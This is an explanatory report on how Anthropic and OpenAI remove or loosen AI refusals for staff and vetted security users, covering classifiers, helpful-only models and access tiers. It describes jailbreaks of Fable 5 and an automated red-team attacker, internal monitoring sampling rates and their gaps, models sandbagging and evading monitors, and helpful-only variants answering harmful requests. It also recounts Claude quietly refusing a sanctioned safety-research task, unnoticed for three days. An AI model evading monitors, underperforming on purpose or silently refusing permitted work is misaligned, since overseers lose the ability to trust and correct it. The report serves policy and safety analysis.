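# Unrestricted AI models and vetted access: the exceptions developers make to AI refusals

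## How AI refusals work and what it means to lift one

Companies that develop large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, build them to decline some requests. If someone asks a commercial model for help with ransomware, the model will normally decline or a separate program will end the exchange before an answer arrives, and both are called refusals.

The companies that train models to refuse also make exceptions. Their staff test versions that were never trained to decline, and approved security and biology researchers outside the company get models with fewer blocks than the public versions. Companies do this because much dangerous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used both to protect and to harm. For example, an exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to take control of the machine running the software. Attackers use exploits to break into systems,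 but engineers also need them to show that a flaw deserves an urgent repair.

### The layers that can stop a request

Someone might ask an AI model for a working exploit for a known flaw in the Firefox browser, one that the latest version fixes but older copies still contain. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses almost exactly this task as a test. The first results for its strongest class of models to reach the general public appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A system card is the long safety document that a developer publishes with a new model. The testers gave each model 50 kinds of crash in Firefox 147, all repaired in version 148, and asked for an exploit that could read a secret file and copy it elsewhere. Each model made five attempts on each kind, 250 in all, against a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine without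 the browser's usual outer defences. With its blocking classifiers off, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 221 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Mythos 5.1, reports 245. Lack of ability is hardly an obstacle any more, so whether a given person gets the exploit depends on the restrictions the developer has put in place.

One obstacle is the model's own training, in which developers reward it for declining certain requests until it does so without any outside check. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes this method and its main weakness. OpenAI's older model o3 had learned to sort requests by apparent intent. When a question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge read like an engineering exercise, o3 gave the full circuit design. When a user asked for the same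 figures but first mentioned wanting to light the charge from a distance, o3 refused. Requests for exploits are also hard to sort by intent. The paper gives "exploit this buffer overflow" (a common kind of memory flaw) as an example of a prompt whose intent is a matter of opinion.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what the training rewards. One grader scores each answer for safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, another scores it for helpfulness, *h*, on the same scale, and the reward is the product:

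r = h × s

A perfect exploit that violates the policy outright earns 1 × 0 = 0. An answer that explains the type of flaw in general terms and points to the repair might earn, say, 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows, whereas o3 had learned either to answer fully or to refuse. The team compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. The new method made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left answers to openly malicious ones about as safe as before. Under either method, the habit of refusing is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so every copy of the weights includes it. A developer who wants a model without it has to train a different version, which is how helpful-only models are made.

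Blocking classifiers are programs separate from the model that screen requests and answers and stop the ones they rate as dangerous. For cyberattacks, Anthropic uses a two-stage system on Fable 5. A probe measures the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second, specially trained language model. The system then uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained it on examples of forbidden exchanges, and then on attacks generated by its own automated red-teamers (red-teaming is attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). Anthropic gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks, which it regards as the route to large-scale abuse.

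On ExploitBench, a set of exploit-writing tasks against the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. The flag came after 27 turns on average, in runs that could last 300, so a block can come after the first message. The outside testing firm 10a Labs found that the classifiers detected both risky keywords and the overall pattern of an operation, once enough of its pieces had appeared together.

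In Claude's own apps, the request then passes to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8 at launch, and the user sees a notice saying so. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a blocked request and a stated reason, unless they have set up a fallback. Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in only 8.8% of the Firefox attempts, so the fallback doesn't much help someone who wanted the exploit.

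Anthropic said at launch that it had set these classifiers to err on the side of blocking, and that they fired in under 5% of sessions. It has since changed what they block more than once. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for flaws but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source. Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), and Anthropic maintains that its protection is no weaker. Each change also affects how many legitimate users need an exception.

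The usage policy, the developer's written rules on what customers may do, works only through the people who apply it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the team that writes the policy also advises on training and enforces the rules against accounts. A user who persuades a model to write an exploit and uses it to attack someone else's network has broken the policy even if every automated check missed it, so the company has grounds to close the account.

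The company has to look across conversations to find such users. Anthropic summarises individual exchanges and then analyses the summaries for each account, which can expose a task that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces. It also watches for unusual spikes in activity and follows hacker forums. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar strength, it decided to keep all traffic, including business customers', for 30 days and to log every time an employee opens the data. At best, this monitoring leaves a record and catches the user before the next exploit, since it cannot take back one the model has already provided.

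One of Anthropic's experiments gives a rough idea of how much each layer contributes. An automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get a target model to complete short hacking tasks, and it could rewind the conversation whenever it was blocked. Against Opus 4.6, which had refusal training but no blocking classifiers for hacking, the attacker completed most of the tasks. It still completed 73% against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8 with their default classifiers, but only 5% against Fable 5. The comparison isn't clean, because the models differ in other ways and many of the tasks were simple. But it fits the Firefox result, since the version of Mythos 5 that wrote exploits in nearly nine out of ten attempts had been through all its refusal training. For this particular request, the classifiers seem to account for most of the blocking.

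### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products, which it describes as configurations with the same weights. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with the classifiers described above. Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber classifiers lifted, went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic has kept this arrangement. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), its November announcement of the current pair, again describes them as the same underlying model.

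Companies can be unclear about what lifting a refusal involves. In its September system card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 once as having no safeguards and elsewhere as having certain safeguards relaxed in particular fields for vetted users. The second description is accurate. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models did, which a model stripped of its refusal training would not do. Anthropic separately mentions a version without that training, which it calls helpful-only. The refusals that remain in Mythos 5.1 still have weaknesses, as it accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Anthropic's Opus 5 did.

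Security professionals outside Glasswing now apply for Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Under its published rules, updated in October 2026, the Firefox request should go through if the team is approved for exploit development, because the cyber classifiers are looser for that team. The biology classifiers still run, and the usage policy applies in full. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data are prohibited at every level of access, as is any request made with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic also warns approved users that the model may still refuse, and the classifiers may still block, work that the programme allows.

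Conversely, the access that Anthropic planned for life scientists in June removed the biology and chemistry classifiers but left the cyber ones in place.

Logging is a partial exception to this pattern. The programme requires participants to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. But an organisation already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos may use the programme internally with no retention. For that customer, two layers are missing, including the record that a later investigation would rely on.

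None of this requires retraining the model. An administrator at the approved organisation turns the access on for a specific workspace or role, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Because this kind of exception is effectively an account setting, it is quick to grant or revoke.

### What counts as an exception

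A developer makes an exception when it lets chosen people use a model with some refusals removed. There are several other ways to get the same exploit, but they are not exceptions because they happen without the developer's consent, without its choosing the users, or both.

A jailbreak, unlike an exception, gets past a model's refusals without the developer's permission, perhaps through a disguised prompt or custom software that feeds the model its task in fragments. Developers look for jailbreaks in order to block them. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed only a few hours to find one that got Fable 5 to answer single attack questions. After about two more days' work, they had extended it to some multi-step tasks, though it didn't reliably work on long ones from start to finish. Another jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted the US government to impose export controls,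 and Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By 1 July both models were back with a new classifier that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

Stealing a model's weights removes more safeguards than a jailbreak does. The classifiers, account checks and logs run on the developer's systems, so they don't apply to a copy run elsewhere. Only the trained refusals remain, and a thief skilled enough to run the model can probably train those away. Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, and names weight theft as one route. In June, it did not believe that such states were prioritizing this.

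Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These developers have consented to people using the model, but they haven't chosen the users and have no account to close if one turns out to be a criminal. The model's only refusals are those in its weights and any that the person running it adds.

The last case is a contract that waives part of the usage policy. A government agency, for example, might negotiate the right to a use that the policy forbids to everyone else. The agency would then have permission, but its requests would meet the same refusals as before unless the company also changed the model or its classifiers. The Cyber Verification Program instead loosens the classifiers and leaves the policy unchanged. A single deal could combine a waiver of the policy with an exception to the refusals.

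The distinction between users and developers matters to law-following AI, the proposal that AI agents refuse illegal actions even when the people they serve command them. A model that refuses an illegal request from any user may still carry it out for its developer, who trains it, configures the classifiers and decides whose requests they screen. How serious this problem is depends on whom companies exempt in practice, how they check those people, what goes wrong, and who is held responsible.

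## Helpful-only models kept inside AI companies

Anthropic makes helpful-only models alongside its production models, and its staff can use them. They are more permissive than the Mythos 5 that approved security teams get because they lack the refusal training that Mythos 5 keeps. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the helpful-only version as having no safeguards.

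### How a developer makes one

A large language model begins as a base model, which the developer trains to predict the next word in a large body of text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, as many web pages do. Further training turns it into an assistant. In preference training, people or another model judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A separate scoring model learns to predict those choices, and the developer trains the assistant to give answers that score well. What the assistant learns depends on the prompts used and the judges' criteria. If the judges always choose the more useful answer, and the developer adds no examples in which refusing a dangerous request is the preferred answer, the result is a helpful-only model.

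Anthropic's researchers had helpful-only models from early on. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) set the goal of an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), paid workers compared model answers in two separate batches. In one, they asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and marked which answer was worse. Keeping the batches separate let the team train one model on helpfulness alone and see how much the two aims conflicted.

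Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (2022) used the helpful-only model to produce training data for a harmless one. The researchers gave it harmful prompts, had it criticise and rewrite its own answers to follow a list of written principles, and trained the harmless model on the rewrites.

The other way to make a helpful-only model is to take a finished assistant and train it to stop refusing. OpenAI's researchers did this to the gpt-oss models before publishing the weights, as Wallace and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. In OpenAI's experience, this brings refusals close to zero without making the model less capable.

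Anthropic currently seems to take this second route. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for February describes helpful-only variants as copies of production models given a small amount of extra training, and states that the company makes one whenever it tests a production model. Because the extra training is light, Anthropic expects most of what it knows about the original model to hold for the copy.

The February report describes how Anthropic put the reduced-refusal version of Opus 4.6 through its automated behavioural audit, in which one model plays the user in a long series of staged situations and another scores the replies. The variant refused almost nothing, apart from rare cases involving suicide methods and the handling of model weights, which the testers had trouble reproducing. In many cases, the variant wrote in its reasoning only that a request was harmful, then answered anyway. The fine-tuning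 therefore seems to preserve much of the model's ability to recognise harm while removing its tendency to act on it. But the model also loses some of its judgement. When the variant graded other models' behaviour, it was much more lenient about cooperation with harmful requests, and Anthropic doesn't generally use such models as graders.

The variant also rarely refused requests even when its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, told it to refuse. A company therefore can't make a helpful-only model safe by writing rules into its prompt, and has to control who can use the model and what it can access. The variant also went along significantly more often with prompts telling it that it had already smuggled its own weights out of the company. Its scores for deception and self-preservation rose modestly but stayed within the low range of recent Claude models.

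Light fine-tuning can also produce a permissive model for customers. Claude Gov, Anthropic's line for classified government work, was at that time a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained further to refuse less in such settings. In tests it cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse, including some outside the behaviours Anthropic had meant to change. The company suspects that the lower refusal rate had generalised. If so, fine-tuning is an imprecise way to grant a narrow exception, and classifiers are better suited to it because a developer can switch them off one subject at a time.

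### Models that resemble them

Like a helpful-only model, a base model has no refusal training, but it hasn't learned to follow instructions. So if it fails to produce a working exploit, that is weak evidence about what an attacker could get from the finished assistant.

A model running without its classifiers can be mistaken for a helpful-only model. The difference came up publicly in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real computer systems during what were meant to be simulated hacking exercises. The models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, but they still had their safety training, and Anthropic stated explicitly that they were not the helpful-only versions. Anthropic later wrote in an assessment of the incidents that running without cyber safeguards is standard in cybersecurity evaluations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models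 compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), researchers do this to measure what the underlying model can do.

OpenAI switches off the outer layer for a different purpose, to test how well a model's own training resists jailbreaks. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several such tests of its new model, run without production safeguards. Half the prompts in the fixed set came from an automated attacker not used in training, to check that the resistance carried over to new attacks. A helpful-only model would fail such a test by design, because it lacks the refusal training being measured. Removing that training as well as the classifiers lets testers measure ability instead.

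Keeping a model unreleased restricts who may use it, which is separate from what the model refuses. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model more powerful than Mythos and did not intend to release it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company's August risk report, which describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic keeps Model 2 for its own work and introduced it first in the parts of the company with better controls. By contrast, it generally keeps helpful-only models out of Claude Code, its coding agent, and doesn't use them for ordinary advice, so that they have fewer chances to sabotage anything.

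### Why companies keep them

If a model refuses to help plan a disinformation campaign, testers do not learn whether it could have run one. The fully trained version of Anthropic's Opus 5 refused the tasks in a test of autonomous influence campaigns, so Anthropic had to rely on the helpful-only version for evidence of the model's ability. It found that version to be well below the level needed to run such a campaign alone. Anthropic again used a helpful-only version in this test for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to their September system card.

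Refusals interfere most with the biology tests, because ordinary Claude models would decline to take part at all. Anthropic wants these tests to show the worst case, in which someone has stolen the model or found a highly effective jailbreak, so it uses a helpful-only model to approximate what that person would have.

Anthropic tested the final release candidate of Opus 4.6 along with several snapshots, which are copies saved at different points in training. Some snapshots had ordinary safety training and some were helpful-only. Some did better on weapons questions and others on hacking or autonomous work. In each field, Anthropic in effect used the highest score that any snapshot reached as its estimate of the model's ability. This is deliberately pessimistic, since no single copy may have all those strengths.

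Even the highest score may understate a model's ability, because the model might sandbag, meaning that it deliberately underperforms in a test. Training it to stop refusing doesn't obviously prevent that. Anthropic names sandbagging as its main concern about helpful-only models. It found no clear sign of it in the Opus 4.6 variant and thinks it very unlikely, but concedes that in many fields it is hard to test for directly. More recently, when OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being caught. Astra was acting under instruction, and OpenAI doesn't report it doing this unprompted in ordinary use. Still, the result makes a low score from a model that seems cooperative weaker evidence of limited ability than it was a year ago.

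Helpful-only models also produce training data for the classifiers that block harmful answers. These classifiers learn from examples of such answers, and a model that refuses to write them is of little use for this work. Anthropic lists producing this data among the purposes of its reduced-refusal models. It also uses them to play users in its behavioural audits, where the simulated user sometimes has to show real knowledge of a dangerous field. In the February audits, the investigator model, which invented the situations and played the user, was a reduced-refusal version of Opus 4.5.

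Refusals can obstruct safety research in other ways. Mowshowitz describes a case from the August report in which Anthropic asked Claude, as part of a controlled experiment, to look for new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave. Claude was willing to improve known methods but not to invent new ones, and the researchers found out only three days later, when someone read the notebook. This troubled Anthropic. Mowshowitz is less sure that Claude was wrong to refuse, since the request was about as dual-use as a request can be, but he thinks it should have refused openly. Either way, researchers who need such work done have a reason to want a model that won't refuse it.

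What an outside evaluator can learn depends on which version of a model the company provides. Tests of the public Fable 5, such as the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak, are useful for showing how long its defences hold, but they show little about what a thief could do with the model once those defences were gone. An outsider with access only to the public Opus 5 also cannot check Anthropic's finding about influence campaigns, because the model will refuse the requests.

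This matters more in some subjects than in others. In hacking, turning off the classifiers is mostly enough, as the Firefox results suggest. In biology, an evaluator probably needs the helpful-only version, or else has to trust the company's account of what it found.

### Who may use them, and who is watching

Anthropic has published more about what helpful-only models are for than about who can use them. The section on them in the February report limits their use by task, and most of the limits are qualified with "generally". It doesn't name the teams that have access, the person who approves it or the records the company keeps. By contrast, the February system card describes the full chain of approval for deciding which safety standard applies to a new model, a decision that helpful-only models help inform. Specialist teams write up the new model's dangerous capabilities, a separate group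 called Alignment Stress Testing criticises the findings, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive make the decision.

The August report also describes how Anthropic monitors staff use of Claude in general. According to Mowshowitz, one automated monitor covers all the reasoning-mode output of most internal users from the most common agent software, and 5% of other such output that shows signs of tool use. A second monitor checks a quarter of the exchanges in which a common coding agent might do something consequential. Of the remaining internal traffic, Anthropic samples 0.2% of what shows signs of tool use, plus about 0.02% of everything, and people review around 50 cases a week. Some non-coding use is exempt from monitoring, though Anthropic logs most of it. Helpful-only models are mostly not used in the coding agent, and writing harmful examples for a classifier needs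 no tools, so much of their work is probably sampled at the lowest rate.

These monitors are also poorly suited to catching people who misuse a model, because they flag models that deceive their users, sabotage tasks or weaken security. If an employee asks a helpful-only model for a dangerous protocol and gets it, most of those criteria would not flag the exchange. One of Anthropic's stated goals is to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, including human ones. In Mowshowitz's reading, the August report describes only marginal progress towards this and its related security goals.

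The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a flag meant only for internal use turned off both the company's biological classifiers and logging. This suggests that even when the flag was used as intended, some staff conversations without classifiers left no record. The flag was also mistakenly applied to outside contractors.

OpenAI describes stricter controls. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI began encrypting saved copies of Astra, restricted access to them, and required a new model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. It monitors every internal run in which an Astra model uses tools, including the model's written reasoning, and the system pages people who can stop the work. Those rules apply to all Astra models, which seems to include any helpful-only copy.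 However, the monitoring wouldn't cover a conversation without tools, and a model can give a dangerous biology answer in plain text alone. In the card's section on internal deployment, OpenAI doesn't mention helpful-only versions or say which employees may use any version.

### Whether published rules of behaviour apply

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents on how their models should behave, but these don't cover every model the companies run. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 applies only to its mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledged in it that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec describe the intended behaviour of the models that power its products. A helpful-only model kept for testing is neither a general-access model nor one that powers a product, so both documents, as worded,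 leave it out.

Exempting helpful-only models from the constitution is defensible, because a helpful-only model that followed it would be useless for its purpose, but the exemption leaves a gap that Anthropic's newer definitions don't fully close. Mowshowitz quotes the August report's definition of misalignment, which covers anything influencing a model's output that a reasonable person, fully informed of the situation, would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, or that conflicts with the model's constitution. By that definition, the same answer can be acceptable in an authorised weapons test and misaligned when an employee wants it for a crime. Training a model to comply in both cases leaves the people who control access solely responsible for making the distinction. This is the hard case for law-following AI, because a rule that binds only the released model doesn't apply to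 the helpful-only copy.

### Keeping fewer of them

Developers probably can't do without helpful-only models altogether. Without them, a developer claiming that a stolen model would be harmless must rely partly on tests in which the model refused the task, and it has fewer realistic examples for training its classifiers. A ban would also do little to stop a thief who could retrain an ordinary copy to remove its refusals.

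The better argument concerns how many helpful-only models there are and how long they stay in service. Anthropic makes a variant for each production model it tests, and it made several for Opus 4.6. Each one in service will answer an intruder with a stolen password or an employee with a grudge, neither of whom has the weights or the skill to retrain them. Taking the model out of service removes that danger. It does less against weight theft by a nation-state. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's protection of its weights still isn't designed to stop one, and a state that stole the ordinary model could retrain it, so deleting the helpful-only copy would delay the state by perhaps a few days.

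Since the fine-tuning is light, a company could in principle keep the recipe and training data, delete the variant after testing, and make another when it needs one. But keeping an old variant as an investigator makes results from successive audits easier to compare, and Anthropic was still using its reduced-refusal Opus 4.5 this way after Opus 4.6 had replaced the ordinary version. Classifiers also need new examples whenever the company changes what they block. A sensible rule would probably keep a few variants in service for named jobs and retire the rest after each round of testing. Anthropic's February account of these models includes no retirement dates and no count of how many are still running.

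## Fewer refusals for vetted security professionals

OpenAI and Anthropic run the two largest programmes that lift refusals for outside users, both for security work. OpenAI began in February 2026 with a scheme that verified users' identities. Anthropic began in April with about 50 organisations it had chosen. Neither programme provides a helpful-only model, and the two remove different layers of refusals.

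### OpenAI: from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for hacking tasks. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) bases its case on the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". Both defenders and intruders could make this request, so OpenAI proposed to check who was making it. Security teams that needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invite-only programme. Trusted users still had to follow the usage policy, and OpenAI meant to stop them from stealing data, making malware or running destructive or unauthorised tests.

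OpenAI offered three levels of access for GPT-5.5. By default, users got the standard safeguards. Verified defenders got more precise safeguards on the same model, for jobs such as analysing malware and checking patches. The most permissive level was a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI previewed it for specialised work such as red-teaming and penetration testing, in which testers break into a system with its owner's permission to see how far an intruder would get.

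On 10 August, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gave approved users the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers removed. Daybreak Red gave them models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI built this model on Sol and trained it further to refuse fewer risky requests and to get better at tasks such as finding unknown flaws and chaining exploits together.

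### What OpenAI's refusal test measured

OpenAI also tested each tier with a set of advanced requests it had written, such as building exploit chains, bypassing logins and gaining administrator rights on a machine, and published how often each model complied. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them under ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0%.

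Removing the classifiers, the only change between the first two figures, raised completions by half a percentage point, so Sol's own training was enough to stop nearly everything in the set. Retraining the model then raised the figure to 95%. The classifiers could still be effective, because removing them doesn't change the result for requests that Sol's training also stops. OpenAI would have to run GPT-5.6-Cyber with the classifiers on to measure their effect alone, and it reports no such result.

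In Anthropic's Firefox test, by contrast, Mythos 5 usually wrote the exploit when its cyber classifiers were off, even though its refusal training was intact. One explanation is that OpenAI relies more on training for these refusals and Anthropic more on classifiers. The wording of the requests probably matters too. Under Daybreak Blue, Sol refused 98% of the requests in one test but beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on the Chrome tasks in ExploitBench at the standard limit of 300 turns.

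OpenAI's published example from the refusal test suggests why. The prompt asks for a complete macOS tool that bypasses the prompts of Keychain, the system's password store, and decrypts Chrome's cookies, the files that keep a user logged in to websites. It doesn't mention whose computer this is or who has agreed to the test. Sol refused with and without classifiers, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber. GPT-5.6-Cyber began to explain how to do it. Benchmark tasks specify a flaw and a contained target, so the model may be more likely to treat them as legitimate research. If so, the 2.0% measures how Sol responds to requests without context, and a Blue user who explains the job may get much more help.

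The test is OpenAI's own, and the company didn't say in its announcement how many requests the test contained or how it chose them. If OpenAI picked requests because Sol tended to refuse them, that would partly explain Sol's low score. The test also measures whether a model complied, not whether its code worked. In another internal test, of finding and writing up flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

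Still, the gap between 2.0% and 95.0% is too large for these doubts to explain. An account setting can't remove refusals trained into a model's weights, so OpenAI had to train a second model. It also has to guard that model against theft, because most of these refusals have already been removed from it.

### Later models and a narrower Blue tier

Since August, Blue has offered less on OpenAI's newer models. Under OpenAI's current rules, Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported models. On GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models, they get fewer refusals only within an organisation that also has Red approval. On GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only Red reduces refusals. This affects independent researchers most, because individuals can no longer apply for Red, although a few have it as an exception.

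OpenAI added another level on 5 November with GPT-6 Cyber, a security model based on Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and test exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Organisations need separate approval to use it, even if they already have Red approval, and OpenAI started with a select group of customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability Critical, the top level of its own risk framework, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux flaws it had reproduced, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same tools.

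Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user also has to turn on a switch that is off by default. Some safeguards remain even under Red.

### Anthropic: from chosen partners to three tiers

Project Glasswing began in April with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. The first partners included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had gained access. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it chose organisations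 for which losing control of their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic offered other security professionals the original Cyber Verification Program for free. Through it, a small testing firm could get fewer refusals from Opus and Sonnet models, which ran with looser classifiers, but could not use Mythos, the strongest model.

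Anthropic merged the two programmes on 6 October. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three new tiers, all of which include Mythos: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Before the merger, only certain vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, according to Park's *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the change. Anthropic's tiers now determine how much the classifiers block, whereas OpenAI's also determine which models a customer can use.

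Anthropic tested the difference that access makes on CyScenarioBench, ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results for Opus 5.5, which made five attempts at each challenge. Without programme access, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Someone approved only for defensive work would therefore usually fail to run a whole attack. Anthropic restricts these users through classifiers, whereas OpenAI's Blue tier relied on trained refusals.

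### The terms compared

The table lists the terms OpenAI and Anthropic had published for each tier as of early December. Several security conditions concern logins. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires proof of identity besides the password. Phishing-resistant MFA, such as a hardware key, doesn't work on a fake login page. An API key is a password that lets a customer's software call the model directly, so anyone who copies it can use the account.

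| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company** | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| **Who may apply** | Adults, companies, governments | Businesses and enterprises | Individuals and organisations | Organisations whose core work is offensive testing | Organisations authorised to test critical systems |
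| **Evidence** | Identity check; details of the work and organisation on request | Same, for more advanced work | Photo ID, or business registration details; description of the work | Also proof of the team's or firm's standing | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks the Red Team tier blocks |
| **Seat limit** | None published | None published | None by default; individual access covers one person | 75 | 25 |
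| **Security** | Hardware keys for individual accounts | Single sign-on and MFA; approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber | MFA; API keys replaced weekly. From 15 December, phishing-resistant MFA and no long-lived keys | Phishing-resistant MFA, company accounts and devices, network controls, background checks | Same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| **Data retention** | Approval brings no exemption; zero retention is a separate arrangement | Same; GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention needs an extra safety set-up | Required, unless already exempt | Required, unless already exempt | Required, unless already exempt |
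| **Permitted work** | Malware analysis, incident response, code review, checking patches | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Also penetration testing and exploit development | Also attacks on critical infrastructure, with permission |
| **Still forbidden** | Unauthorised or malicious work; resale; use for customers | Same | Extortion, denial of service, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference | Same; classifiers also block ransomware deployment and tests of high-risk safety systems | Same list as Defense Access |
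| **Decision time** | No published target | No published target | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | No target |

The sign-on requirement for Daybreak Red comes from TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, a software directory's listing, and is less certain than the rest.

Anthropic asks applicants for Red Team Access for unusually specific evidence. A company's own red team has to document the company's security programme, for instance with a current ISO 27001 certificate or a bug bounty, run for at least a year, that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The team must also give its name, its lead and a rough headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It has to show that it does this work with professional certificates, public research or a redacted test report.

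A specialist testing firm can qualify for consideration with a single item in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or recent credit for a flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Smaller firms with neither need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic wants links it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't be enough. These documents may show that an applicant is a real security firm, but its staff's intentions are much harder to check.

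Anthropic relies on applicants to attest that they meet most of the security conditions, but its developer console enforces a few directly. Every administrator counts towards the seat limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. In the Red Team and Specialized tiers, an administrator can add only people from the team named in the application. The US government works with Anthropic to review each applicant for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members moved into that tier without needing new approval for the models they already used.

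Neither company lets approved customers pass their access on to others. OpenAI forbids any use for outside customers under Daybreak and sends firms that want to serve them to a separate partner programme. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, where the firm's own staff run the model and the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It also considers defensive products if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet approve products that let customers write prompts, which would in effect leave the vetting to the reseller.

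If the evidence doesn't support the tier an applicant requests, Anthropic can grant a lower one while it continues the review. Applicants it turns down can reapply after seven days. OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees approval.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

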